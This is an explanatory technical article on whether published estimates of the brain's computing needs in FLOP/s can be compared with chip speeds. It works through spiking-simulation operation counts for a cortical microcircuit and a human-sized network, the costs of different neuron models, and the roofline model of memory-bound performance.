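# Can operation counts for spiking brain emulation and dense neural networks be compared?

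## What do the published operations-per-second figures for a brain count?

Since the 1980s, roboticists, neuroscientists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to estimate how much computing power is equivalent to a human brain, mostly in arithmetic operations per second. Some estimate what a computer would need to run a model of the brain neuron by neuron, and others what it would need to do the brain's work, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, by any method. Their answers range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. People compare these figures with one another and with the advertised speeds of computers to judge when machines might match a brain and what those machines would cost. Whether these comparisons make sense depends on what each author counted.

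### Neurons, operations and rated speeds

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or signalling cells, which Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, rounds to 100 billion. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane, which signals from other neurons raise or lower. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along an output fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons. The spike can make a synapse release chemicals that change the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers usually represent the size of this change with a single number, the synaptic weight. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, a brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

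A computer model of this activity stores the voltages and weights as numbers and updates them by arithmetic. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Manufacturers quote a rated speed for each chip, which is the most FLOP/s it can reach at a stated numerical precision (the number of bits in each number). Programs usually run below this speed. A program's utilisation is the useful FLOP/s it achieves divided by the machine's rated speed.

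Memory bandwidth, the maximum number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the arithmetic units, often keeps a chip below its rated speed. Suppose a chip has a rated speed of 100 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 1 trillion bytes per second, and a program uses it to add two very long lists of numbers, entry by entry. Each number takes up four bytes, and the chip must fetch two numbers and store one for every addition, so 12 bytes move per FLOP. The memory bandwidth therefore allows about 83 billion additions per second, a utilisation of 0.08 per cent of the rated speed. Doing 100 trillion of these additions per second would take about 1,200 such chips, although one would be enough according to the rated speed. Engineers call a program like this memory-bound.

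In brain estimates, FLOP/s is the number of operations a task requires each second, while in chip ratings it is the number the chip could perform each second if data always arrived on time.

### Estimates for running a model of the brain

Much of the vocabulary the field still uses comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Formally, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output depends on its state. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same output for the same input, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same, up to a one-to-one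 translation between the two sets of states.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because nothing in it corresponds to the memory trace in the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. (In everyday use, neuroscientists call any run of a brain model a simulation.)

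An emulation estimate is the computing power needed to run an emulation at a stated level of detail. Once they have chosen a level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the number of things the model tracks by the FLOP needed to advance one of them by one time step, then by the number of time steps in a second of brain time. Carlsmith reports that their estimates rise with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that simulates the random behaviour of single molecules.

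The workshop's participants thought the answer lay well inside that range. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, lists the three levels they found most plausible:

- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, in which each neuron is a simple unit that sums its inputs and fires;
- 10²² for electrophysiology, which adds the electrical currents along the neuron's branches;
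- 10²⁵ for the metabolome, which adds the chemistry inside cells.

This was an informal poll, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

The spiking level matters most for a comparison with AI hardware, since researchers have run models at that level approaching the size of a human brain. Carlsmith doubts the roadmap's arithmetic there. The method that Sandberg and Bostrom use elsewhere in their table gives 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for 10¹⁵ entities (in effect, synapses), at 10 FLOP per entity per step and 1,000 steps per second. That is ten times the printed figure, a small discrepancy in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude. The factor of 1,000 for time steps matters more, because it counts operations for every synapse in every millisecond, including the great majority in which no spike arrives.

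Sandberg and Bostrom also used their figures to estimate dates. In the rows that appear in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, they estimate that a million dollars would first buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 on their supercomputer projection and in 2042 on their commodity computer projection. To get these dates, they treated a count of operations as though it were the rated speed of a computer for sale.

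The comparison is still standard. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated it in 2025 for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons, meaning that they have no spatial extent. Each has a single voltage that jumps with each input, drifts back towards rest and resets after a spike. Simulating one takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The more complex model divides every neuron into five connected compartments and uses Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which follow the opening and closing of ion channels. These equations can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond for a single compartment. This model's synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Neither model includes the long-term changes in synapses that would let an emulation form new memories, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither is an upper bound.

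They calculate each total by counting the operations in a model's equations and multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses in the animal. They then plot the totals beside the peak performance of real machines. By this measure, modern GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that also run most AI systems) could handle the brain of a worm or a fly, while a mouse brain would need a relatively small cluster and a human brain a very large one. For a human brain in the five-compartment version, the data files behind the chart give about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Synapses account for 98 per cent of that, because there are 170 trillion of them and each needs 8 FLOP per time step, at 10,000 time steps per second.

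The comparison includes Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs. Its theoretical peak exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a rate that the chips approach only when multiplying matrices. Dividing that peak by the figure for a human brain suggests that Colossus could run seven of them. Zanichelli and colleagues do not do this division, and they qualify even the weaker claim that such a cluster could run one. They write that their figures represent the theoretical load of the core model equations, and that software, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and utilisation can all lead to "practical simulation times differing from what raw FLOPS might suggest". For models the size of a mammal's brain, they name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of arithmetic speed, which has grown faster than both for decades.

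Zanichelli and colleagues also give totals for event-driven versions of the same models. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, typically each 0.1 milliseconds, while an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. They report that this lowers the totals by about two orders of magnitude or more. That reduction looks too large for the five-compartment human model, because its neurons still need an update at every step. If those updates account for 2 per cent of the time-based total, the saving cannot exceed a factor of about fifty. They add that in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, the extra work of tracking events can cancel the gain. One brain modelled at one level of detail therefore has at least two operation counts, and the program with the lower count may not run proportionally faster.

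### Estimates for doing the brain's work

A functional anchor is an estimate of the computing power sufficient to perform the brain's tasks, by whatever method. The roboticist Hans Moravec produced an early one in 1988 from the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He judged that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, then multiplied by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

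The retina is a convenient starting point because researchers know broadly what it does and can measure both the light that enters it and the spikes that leave along roughly a million optic nerve fibres. But Carlsmith points out that the rest of the brain may differ from the retina, and that nobody is sure how much computation it would take to replicate the retina's function fully. Some recent deep neural networks built to predict the spikes of single neurons use 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell or more. If each of the retina's million output cells needed its own model running at 10⁷ FLOP/s, the retina alone would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these models little weight, since a network that predicts a cell well using many operations does not prove that one using fewer couldn't.

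Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, published two kinds of estimate in 2005. For the brain's function, he extrapolated from a simulation of a region of the cerebellum with 10⁴ neurons, which needed about 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. (A similar extrapolation from a model of how the brain locates sounds gave him 10¹⁴.) For a simulation detailed enough to preserve an individual personality, he counted synaptic transactions. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and about 200 transactions per second at each connection, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ transactions per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per transaction to cover interactions among inputs on the receiving neuron's branches, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ figures differ partly because they answer different questions and partly because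 the second assumes 200 transactions per second. At one per second, which is closer to what neurons seem to average, 10¹⁹ falls to 10¹⁷.

In 2019, Eric Drexler compared the FLOP/s that deep-learning programs for vision, speech recognition and translation require with the share of the brain that does similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough for the whole brain. These programs are dense or nearly dense networks, which a computer evaluates mainly by multiplying full matrices. Moravec and Kurzweil did not start from such networks, so functional anchors don't all describe one sort of program either.

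### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote the most thorough study of this question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), after consulting more than 30 experts. He used evidence about the brain to look for a number of FLOP/s that we have reason to think is enough for any task a brain can perform. He compares this to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting the bricks in the existing bridge gives you a number that is enough, but doesn't tell you the smallest number that would be.

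In his main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, he estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He divides the total into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and everything else (diffusing chemicals, the non-neuronal cells called glia, electric fields and so on). He is most interested in the argument that signalling and learning together can be modelled with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and that the rest adds little. He finds this plausible but not at all certain.

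Signalling has two parts, and the first is the traffic at synapses:

FLOP/s for synapses = spikes through synapses per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

A "spike through a synapse" is one spike crossing one synapse to reach a target neuron, which simulation researchers call a synaptic event. Carlsmith estimates how many occur per second by multiplying the number of synapses by an average firing rate. Many older estimates assume about 100 spikes per second. He thinks this is far too high, chiefly because spikes use so much energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

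Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per event. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model only has to add the synaptic weight to the target's voltage, with no multiplication. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. His high estimate is 100 FLOP per event. Real synapses act over some milliseconds rather than instantly, and one author he cites allows 40 FLOP for that time course alone, so 100 covers it and leaves a margin for things he may have missed. Multiplying the low and high estimates by the corresponding event rates gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

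The second part is the firing decision, the process by which a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. Synapses outnumber neurons by three to four orders of magnitude, but a model typically has to update every neuron a thousand times per second or more, while an average synapse receives a spike once per second or less, so the two ratios roughly cancel. The simple neuron models that Carlsmith lists use 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per neuron per second of brain time. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as much as the synapses require at one FLOP per event and the highest event rate. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, at about 10⁶ FLOP/s each, would raise this to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

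Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He warns readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. Known gaps in neuroscience support his caution. For example, nobody has yet built a model of even the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* that behaves like the animal across a wide range of situations.

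Two of Carlsmith's assumptions determine what the 10¹⁵ figure can be used for. One is that the machine's resources other than arithmetic are "available in amounts adequate to make full use" of the FLOP/s, meaning that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic. He recognizes that this is unrealistic, since arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. He gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich's program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which required a great deal of arithmetic that is not included in any count of the model's own operations.

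Carlsmith says that his figures do not directly show "which concrete computers can replicate human-level task performance", even to someone who finds them credible. This is easy to forget because he also plots the figures alongside the rated speeds of real hardware, such as the V100, a GPU that runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs about $10,000. Ten V100s add up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000, but it doesn't follow that they could run the kind of model he has in mind.

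Carlsmith also assumes that a synapse requires no operations when no spike is arriving, which he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Existing neural-network programs often perform operations on zeros, but he regards this as an engineering problem rather than evidence of what the task requires. He says the budget could rise by a few orders of magnitude if the assumption is wrong.

Counting synaptic updates only when spikes occur, rather than at every time step, is enough to bring the roadmap's emulation estimate into the middle of Carlsmith's range for "function". The roadmap's formula for the spiking level uses 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 FLOP per update. With 1,000 time steps per second, it gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If updates are counted only for spikes, at Carlsmith's firing rates, the same synapses require 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and simple neurons add about 10¹⁵ more. Both calculations describe the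 same brain at the same level of detail.

His estimate is functional in aim, since he only wants the tasks done, but he reaches it by counting scattered events in something very like a spiking emulation, so it is of little use for judging dense networks. There is a sharper contrast between the work counted in all of these estimates and the speeds at which manufacturers rate machines.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What the author multiplies |
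|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | a program for the retina, scaled up to the brain |
| Kurzweil, function | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | programs for hearing and the cerebellum, scaled up |
| Kurzweil, personality | 10¹⁹ | synapses × 200 transactions per second × 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking level | 10¹⁸ (10¹⁹ by their own method) | synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 10 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, five-compartment model | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 8, plus neurons |
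| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, best guess near 10¹⁵ | synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100, plus firing decisions and learning |

### Three ways for the figures to be comparable

The 2025 figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is 14,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The meaning of that ratio depends on which of three questions one is asking.

The two estimates count the same kind of operation, in a limited sense, provided both are really in FLOP, because an addition is the same operation in any program. Many of the older figures are not in FLOP. Moravec and Kurzweil count "calculations", others count synapse operations or bits, and Carlsmith did not try to convert these units into FLOP. Precision varies too. Carlsmith has 8-bit arithmetic in mind for synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16 bits, and a standard FLOP uses 32. These discrepancies are real but small compared with a factor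 of 14,000.

Programs with equal operation counts can need different amounts of hardware. The program that adds two lists would need 1,200 chips to perform as many operations per second as a program better suited to the chip gets from one. A ratio between operation counts is also a ratio between machines only if both programs reach the same utilisation, and Carlsmith's idealisation leaves out differences in utilisation. AI Impacts tried to account for them by starting from communication. They estimated how many connections per second the brain's signals traverse, looked up how much arithmetic computers typically have for each connection they can traverse per second, and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 10 to 300 times Carlsmith's best guess, and he mentions it without having vetted it. The AI Impacts estimate describes a machine with enough communication capacity, whereas Carlsmith's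 covers only the arithmetic.

Two systems with equal operation counts may differ in what they can do. A weather model running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cannot hold a conversation. A faithful emulation at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and a well-designed program at 10¹⁵ might also do the same tasks equally well, and the 14,000 would then measure the computation needed to do them the brain's way, at that level of detail and with that counting rule. For this reason Carlsmith declines to name a number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, and offers his own figure only as one that is big enough for the brain's tasks. "Equivalent" could refer to the FLOP/s needed for those tasks by any method, by a system that works as the brain does, or by one that engineers could realistically find through training. It could also rest on some other analogy with computers, though he suspects that this reading reduces to one of the others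 or raises questions of its own.

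## How many operations does one second of spiking simulation contain?

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so operations are easier to count in a small network with a published specification, such as the cortical microcircuit benchmark. This model by Potjans and Diesmann represents one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and developers of spiking simulators use it to compare their programs. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for the count: 77,169 neurons, an average of 3,880 synapses per neuron (about 300 million in all), 3.2 spikes per neuron per second and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

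### One simulation cycle

The benchmark uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Between spikes, the neuron's voltage V, measured from its resting value, follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −V + R × I

where I is the current flowing into the neuron, R is the electrical resistance of its membrane, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. Each arriving spike adds a synaptic weight to I, which then decays exponentially.

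A simulator spreads the neurons over many processor cores and repeats the same cycle until it has covered the required stretch of biological time. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the cycle into four phases, using the terminology of NEST, an open-source simulator:

1. Update: each core advances its own neurons and records which of them crossed the threshold.
2. Collocate: the program packs the identity numbers of the neurons that spiked into short lists.
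3. Communicate: the cores exchange these lists.
4. Deliver: for every spike it receives, a core looks up the synapses through which that spike reaches its target neurons, and adds each synapse's weight to the target's input.

The update takes very little arithmetic. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of methods, point out that when a neuron's equations are linear, advancing it by one step amounts to multiplying its variables by a fixed matrix. For the neuron above, this comes to two lines:

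new I = a × I + weights arriving in this step

new V = b × V + c × I + d

The program calculates a, b, c and d once before the run starts, from the time constants, the step length and any constant background input. Each update then consists of three multiplications and three additions, plus a comparison of V with the threshold. Programs differ in the details, so 5 to 10 FLOP per update is a reasonable range. The benchmark's neurons also need background input from the rest of the brain. Some programs supply it by drawing random spikes, which adds work to every step. Others use an equivalent constant current, which preserves the statistics of the network's activity.

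A spike takes between 0.1 milliseconds and several milliseconds to arrive, depending on the synapse, so the program stores its weight until then. Each neuron has a ring buffer, a row of slots that the program reuses in a circle, with one slot for each coming time step. Suppose the buffer has 60 slots, numbered 0 to 59, and the simulation has reached slot 50. If a spike has a delay of 15 steps, the program adds the synapse's weight to slot 5, because 50 + 15 = 65, which wraps around to 5. If other spikes are due at the same neuron in the same step, their weights are added to the same slot. Fifteen steps later, the update phase reads the sum and clears the slot.

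Delays also determine how often the cores must exchange spikes. No spike can affect another neuron before the shortest delay in the network has passed, so each core can compute independently for that long. In the microcircuit the shortest delay is one step, so the cores exchange spikes at every step. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) uses a different test network in which every delay is 1.5 milliseconds, so the cores exchange spikes only once every 15 steps.

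To process a synaptic event, the simulator reads the synapse's target, weight and delay, works out which slot to update, and adds the weight to the value already there. Only the addition is a FLOP. The rest is memory access and integer arithmetic, which a FLOP count leaves out.

### Why the clock drives neurons and spikes drive synapses

A program can update neurons and synapses in either a time-based (also called clock-driven) or an event-driven way, and most large simulators combine the two. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) analysed three published models, two with point neurons and one with fully branched neurons. In all three, the program updates the neurons at each time step and handles synaptic events as they occur.

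The microcircuit's figures show why this makes sense. At 3.2 spikes per second, a synapse carries a spike once in about 3,100 steps. It doesn't change in between, so a program has no reason to process it at those steps. But a neuron receives spikes through 3,880 synapses, or about 12,400 spikes per second, which is slightly more than one per step. A program that updated a neuron at each arriving spike would therefore perform more updates than one that updated it once per step. It would also have to keep all the spikes in time order and, for many neuron models, predict when the voltage will next cross the threshold. Brette and colleagues describe event-driven programs as harder to write and less widely applicable.

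Event-driven programs can calculate spike times exactly. A clock-driven program usually rounds each spike to the nearest tick, and it can miss a threshold crossing that begins and ends between two ticks. Shorter steps reduce these errors, and the standard rules for the microcircuit benchmark specify steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

The program can ignore a synapse between spikes only because it tracks one total current per neuron. If it tracked each synapse's decaying current separately, it would have to update 300 million currents at every step. Brette and colleagues explain that when the currents decay at the same rate and add up, their sum obeys the same equation as each current does, so the neuron needs only one current variable, the I in the equations above. A single addition per event, Carlsmith's low estimate, is enough here because the program calculates the time course of the inputs once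 per neuron per step, however many spikes have arrived.

The shortcut fails for synapses whose effects do not add linearly, such as those that saturate under heavy use. A program that models such synapses may have to update every synapse at every step, as the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

### The count for the microcircuit

Brette and colleagues write the cost of one second of biological time as

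c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The cost of one neuron update is c_U, and the cost of one synaptic event is c_P. The totals that follow come from putting the benchmark's figures into this formula. They are not published measurements.

One simulated second of the microcircuit contains about 7.7 × 10⁸ neuron updates (N/dt = 77,169 × 10,000) and about 9.6 × 10⁸ synaptic events (F × N × p = 3.2 × 77,169 × 3,880). Schöfmann and colleagues recorded an average of 222,580,247 spikes over 15 simulated minutes, which at 3,880 targets per spike also gives about 9.6 × 10⁸ synaptic events per second.

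At 5 to 10 FLOP each, the updates need 3.9 to 7.7 × 10⁹ FLOP. The events add just under 10⁹, for a total of roughly 5 to 9 × 10⁹ FLOP per simulated second. The updates account for 80 to 89 per cent of the arithmetic, even though there are more events than updates.

### The same network as a full matrix

A dense network instead stores a weight for every possible pair of neurons, with a zero where there is no synapse, and multiplies the whole table by the neurons' outputs. For the microcircuit, the table would have 77,169 × 77,169 entries, or nearly 6 billion. Doing this multiplication at every step would take about 6 × 10¹³ multiply-accumulates per simulated second, or about 62,000 for each synaptic event.

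This factor of 62,000 comes from sparse wiring and sparse firing. A neuron has synapses onto only about one in 20 of the others, so 95 per cent of the table is zeros. In any step, only one neuron in 3,125 spikes, or about 25 of the 77,169. Multiplying 20 by 3,125 gives roughly 62,000. Sparse firing saves far more work than sparse wiring in this network, but the saving from sparse firing depends on the step length. With steps of 1 millisecond, one neuron in about 310 would spike per step, and the factor would fall to 6,200.

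One could defend an even higher count than the full matrix gives, because a single matrix of weights doesn't include the delays. A program could use a separate matrix for each possible delay. With the 60 steps that Schöfmann and colleagues allow for, the count would rise to about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates. Nobody would simulate the microcircuit this way, but the program would simulate the same network and produce the same spikes.

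A "nominal" operation count assumes a calculation for every connection at every step, whether or not the calculation has any effect. It can therefore exceed the number of events by several orders of magnitude. The table compares the counts for the microcircuit and for a network the size of a human brain, which is discussed below.

| What is counted, per simulated second | Microcircuit | Human scale |
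|---|---|---|
| Neuron updates, 0.1 ms steps | 7.7 × 10⁸ | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synaptic events | 9.6 × 10⁸ | 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Every existing synapse at every step | 3.0 × 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| Every pair of neurons at every step | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 7.4 × 10²⁵ |

Real programs also perform operations that are in none of these rows. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit on four Graphcore IPUs, chips designed mainly for machine learning. In their fastest configuration, 16 cores hold separate copies of the same neurons' ring buffers so that they can share the work of delivering spikes. At every step the program adds the 16 copies together, which takes 15 additions per neuron, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ per simulated second. That is more than all of the model's own arithmetic, but the extra additions are worthwhile because delivery is still the slowest phase even when the cores share it.

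### The count for a human-sized network

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. The synapse count is at the low end of the usual range. The range for the firing rate is 1 to 3 spikes per second, where 1 is the top of Carlsmith's range and 3 is roughly the rate in the microcircuit.

At steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the network needs 8.6 × 10¹⁴ neuron updates per simulated second, or 4.3 to 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events add one FLOP each. The total is about 4 to 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the updates make up at least 93 per cent of it. Their share is larger than in the microcircuit because the network has fewer synapses per neuron. Its 100 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons give an average of fewer than 1,200, less than a third of the benchmark's 3,880. With 10¹⁵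 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, the events would need 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, still less than the updates.

Increasing the time step to 1 millisecond cuts the number of updates tenfold and leaves the number of events unchanged, provided the neurons fire at the same rate. The total falls to between 0.5 and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and updates account for 59 to 90 per cent of it. The choice of time step alone can therefore put the estimate at about Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ or at several times that.

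The longer step reduces accuracy because spike times become ten times coarser and the program can no longer represent the shortest delays. This may be harmless if one only wants average firing rates, but an emulation that has to reproduce the timing of individual spikes would probably need the shorter step.

The full-matrix count grows much faster than the others because it rises with the square of the number of neurons, while the number of synapses per neuron stays in the thousands. At human scale it comes to 7.4 × 10²⁵ multiply-accumulates per simulated second, or 250 to 740 billion for each synaptic event, which makes it almost useless for estimating how many operations a spiking simulation needs.

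### What the neuron model adds

The counts so far assume one of the simplest neuron models in use. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compared 11 models by the number of floating-point operations needed to simulate one neuron for 1 millisecond. Izhikevich assumed the Euler method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the current value. He chose steps short enough for what he considered reasonable accuracy. The last column of the table multiplies his counts by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 milliseconds, and leaves out synaptic events.

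| Neuron model | Time step | FLOP per ms | Human scale, FLOP per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 7 | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 1 ms | 10 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Resonate-and-fire | 1 ms | 10 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Integrate-and-fire-or-burst | 1 ms | 9 to 13 | 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich's own model (2003) | 1 ms | 13 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
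| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 0.25 ms | 72 | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 0.25 ms | 120 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Wilson | 0.25 ms | 180 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Morris-Lecar | 0.1 ms | 600 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley total is 300 times the total for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons take so many operations to simulate, the 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events make up at most 0.3 per cent of the arithmetic, and a tenfold error in the firing rate would hardly change the total.

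Part of the factor of 300 comes from the time steps. A Hodgkin-Huxley step takes 120 FLOP, 30 times as many as a leaky integrate-and-fire step, and the remaining factor of ten arises because Izhikevich uses a step ten times as long for the simpler neuron. The microcircuit benchmark requires steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which raises the simpler neuron's count from 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. This would explain why Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 for this model. Carlsmith's figures for simple neurons, 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second, also correspond to steps of 1 millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, his 10¹¹ neurons would need 5 to 13 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for their firing decisions, instead of about 10¹⁵.

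Izhikevich's choice of time steps also favours his own model, which needs 13 FLOP per millisecond against 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long used three integration methods to work out the time steps each model needs for an accurate solution. They concluded that the two models need comparable amounts of computation and that leaky integrate-and-fire needs the least. Izhikevich's table is therefore a good record of the operations in one step, but ranking the models by total operations depends on how accurate the results have to be. The count per step also depends on a convention, since his 120 FLOP for Hodgkin-Huxley assumes that evaluating an exponential takes ten operations.

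Izhikevich lists 20 features of the way real neurons fire, such as bursts and a gradual slowing under steady input. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which needs the fewest operations, reproduces very few of them, and he calls it one of the worst models to use in simulations unless the aim is to prove mathematical results. The microcircuit benchmark and the human-scale run both use it. If he is right about what matters in a neuron, the low counts above describe networks that are too simple to be good emulations, however many neurons they contain. His own model would reproduce many of the missing features for about three times the FLOP at the same step length, so his objection is more serious for the science than for the operation count. An emulation that needed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, or neurons with many compartments, would raise the count much more.

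Operation counts per neuron are also easy to misapply. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, makes a first guess at the computing power needed for the brain of a fruit fly, which has 135,000 neurons. He multiplies the neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second to get about 10⁹ FLOP/s. To allow for realistic neurons, he multiplies this by 1.2 × 10⁶, Izhikevich's figure for the FLOP needed to simulate one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for a second, and gets 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But the 10⁹ is the number of synaptic events per second, so he is counting the operations for a full second of neuron simulation at every event. The formula from Brette and colleagues instead adds the operations for neurons to those for synaptic events. The neurons need 135,000 × 1.2 × 10⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the events add roughly 1 per cent, so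 Collins's figure is more than 7,000 times too high for neurons of this type. He wants neurons with many compartments, and Izhikevich's figure covers only one, so the corrected total is too low for his purpose. To reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though, each of the fly's neurons would need about 7,400 compartments.

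## Why can dense networks use most of a chip's rated speed when spiking simulations cannot?

To reach its rated speed, a chip has to perform many operations on each number it fetches from memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs per byte it moves from memory. The list-adding program described earlier moves 12 bytes per addition, so its arithmetic intensity is 1/12, or about 0.08 FLOP per byte. Spike delivery's is slightly lower. Multiplying two large matrices can reach hundreds of FLOP per byte.

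### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave a simple formula for the highest speed a program can reach on a given machine:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of rated speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A program's attainable speed rises with its arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's rated speed, then stays constant. The intensity at which it levels off, called the break-even intensity, equals the rated speed divided by the memory bandwidth. A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound, while one with a higher intensity can in principle run at the rated speed.

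Williams and his co-authors count only the bytes that travel to or from main memory, not the data that the processor gets from its caches, the small, fast memories that keep recently used data on the chip. The same program can therefore have a higher intensity on a chip with larger caches.

One example is a dual-core AMD Opteron processor with a break-even intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte. Its four-core successor had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth, so its break-even intensity rose to 4.4. The chips that now run AI systems have break-even intensities in the hundreds.

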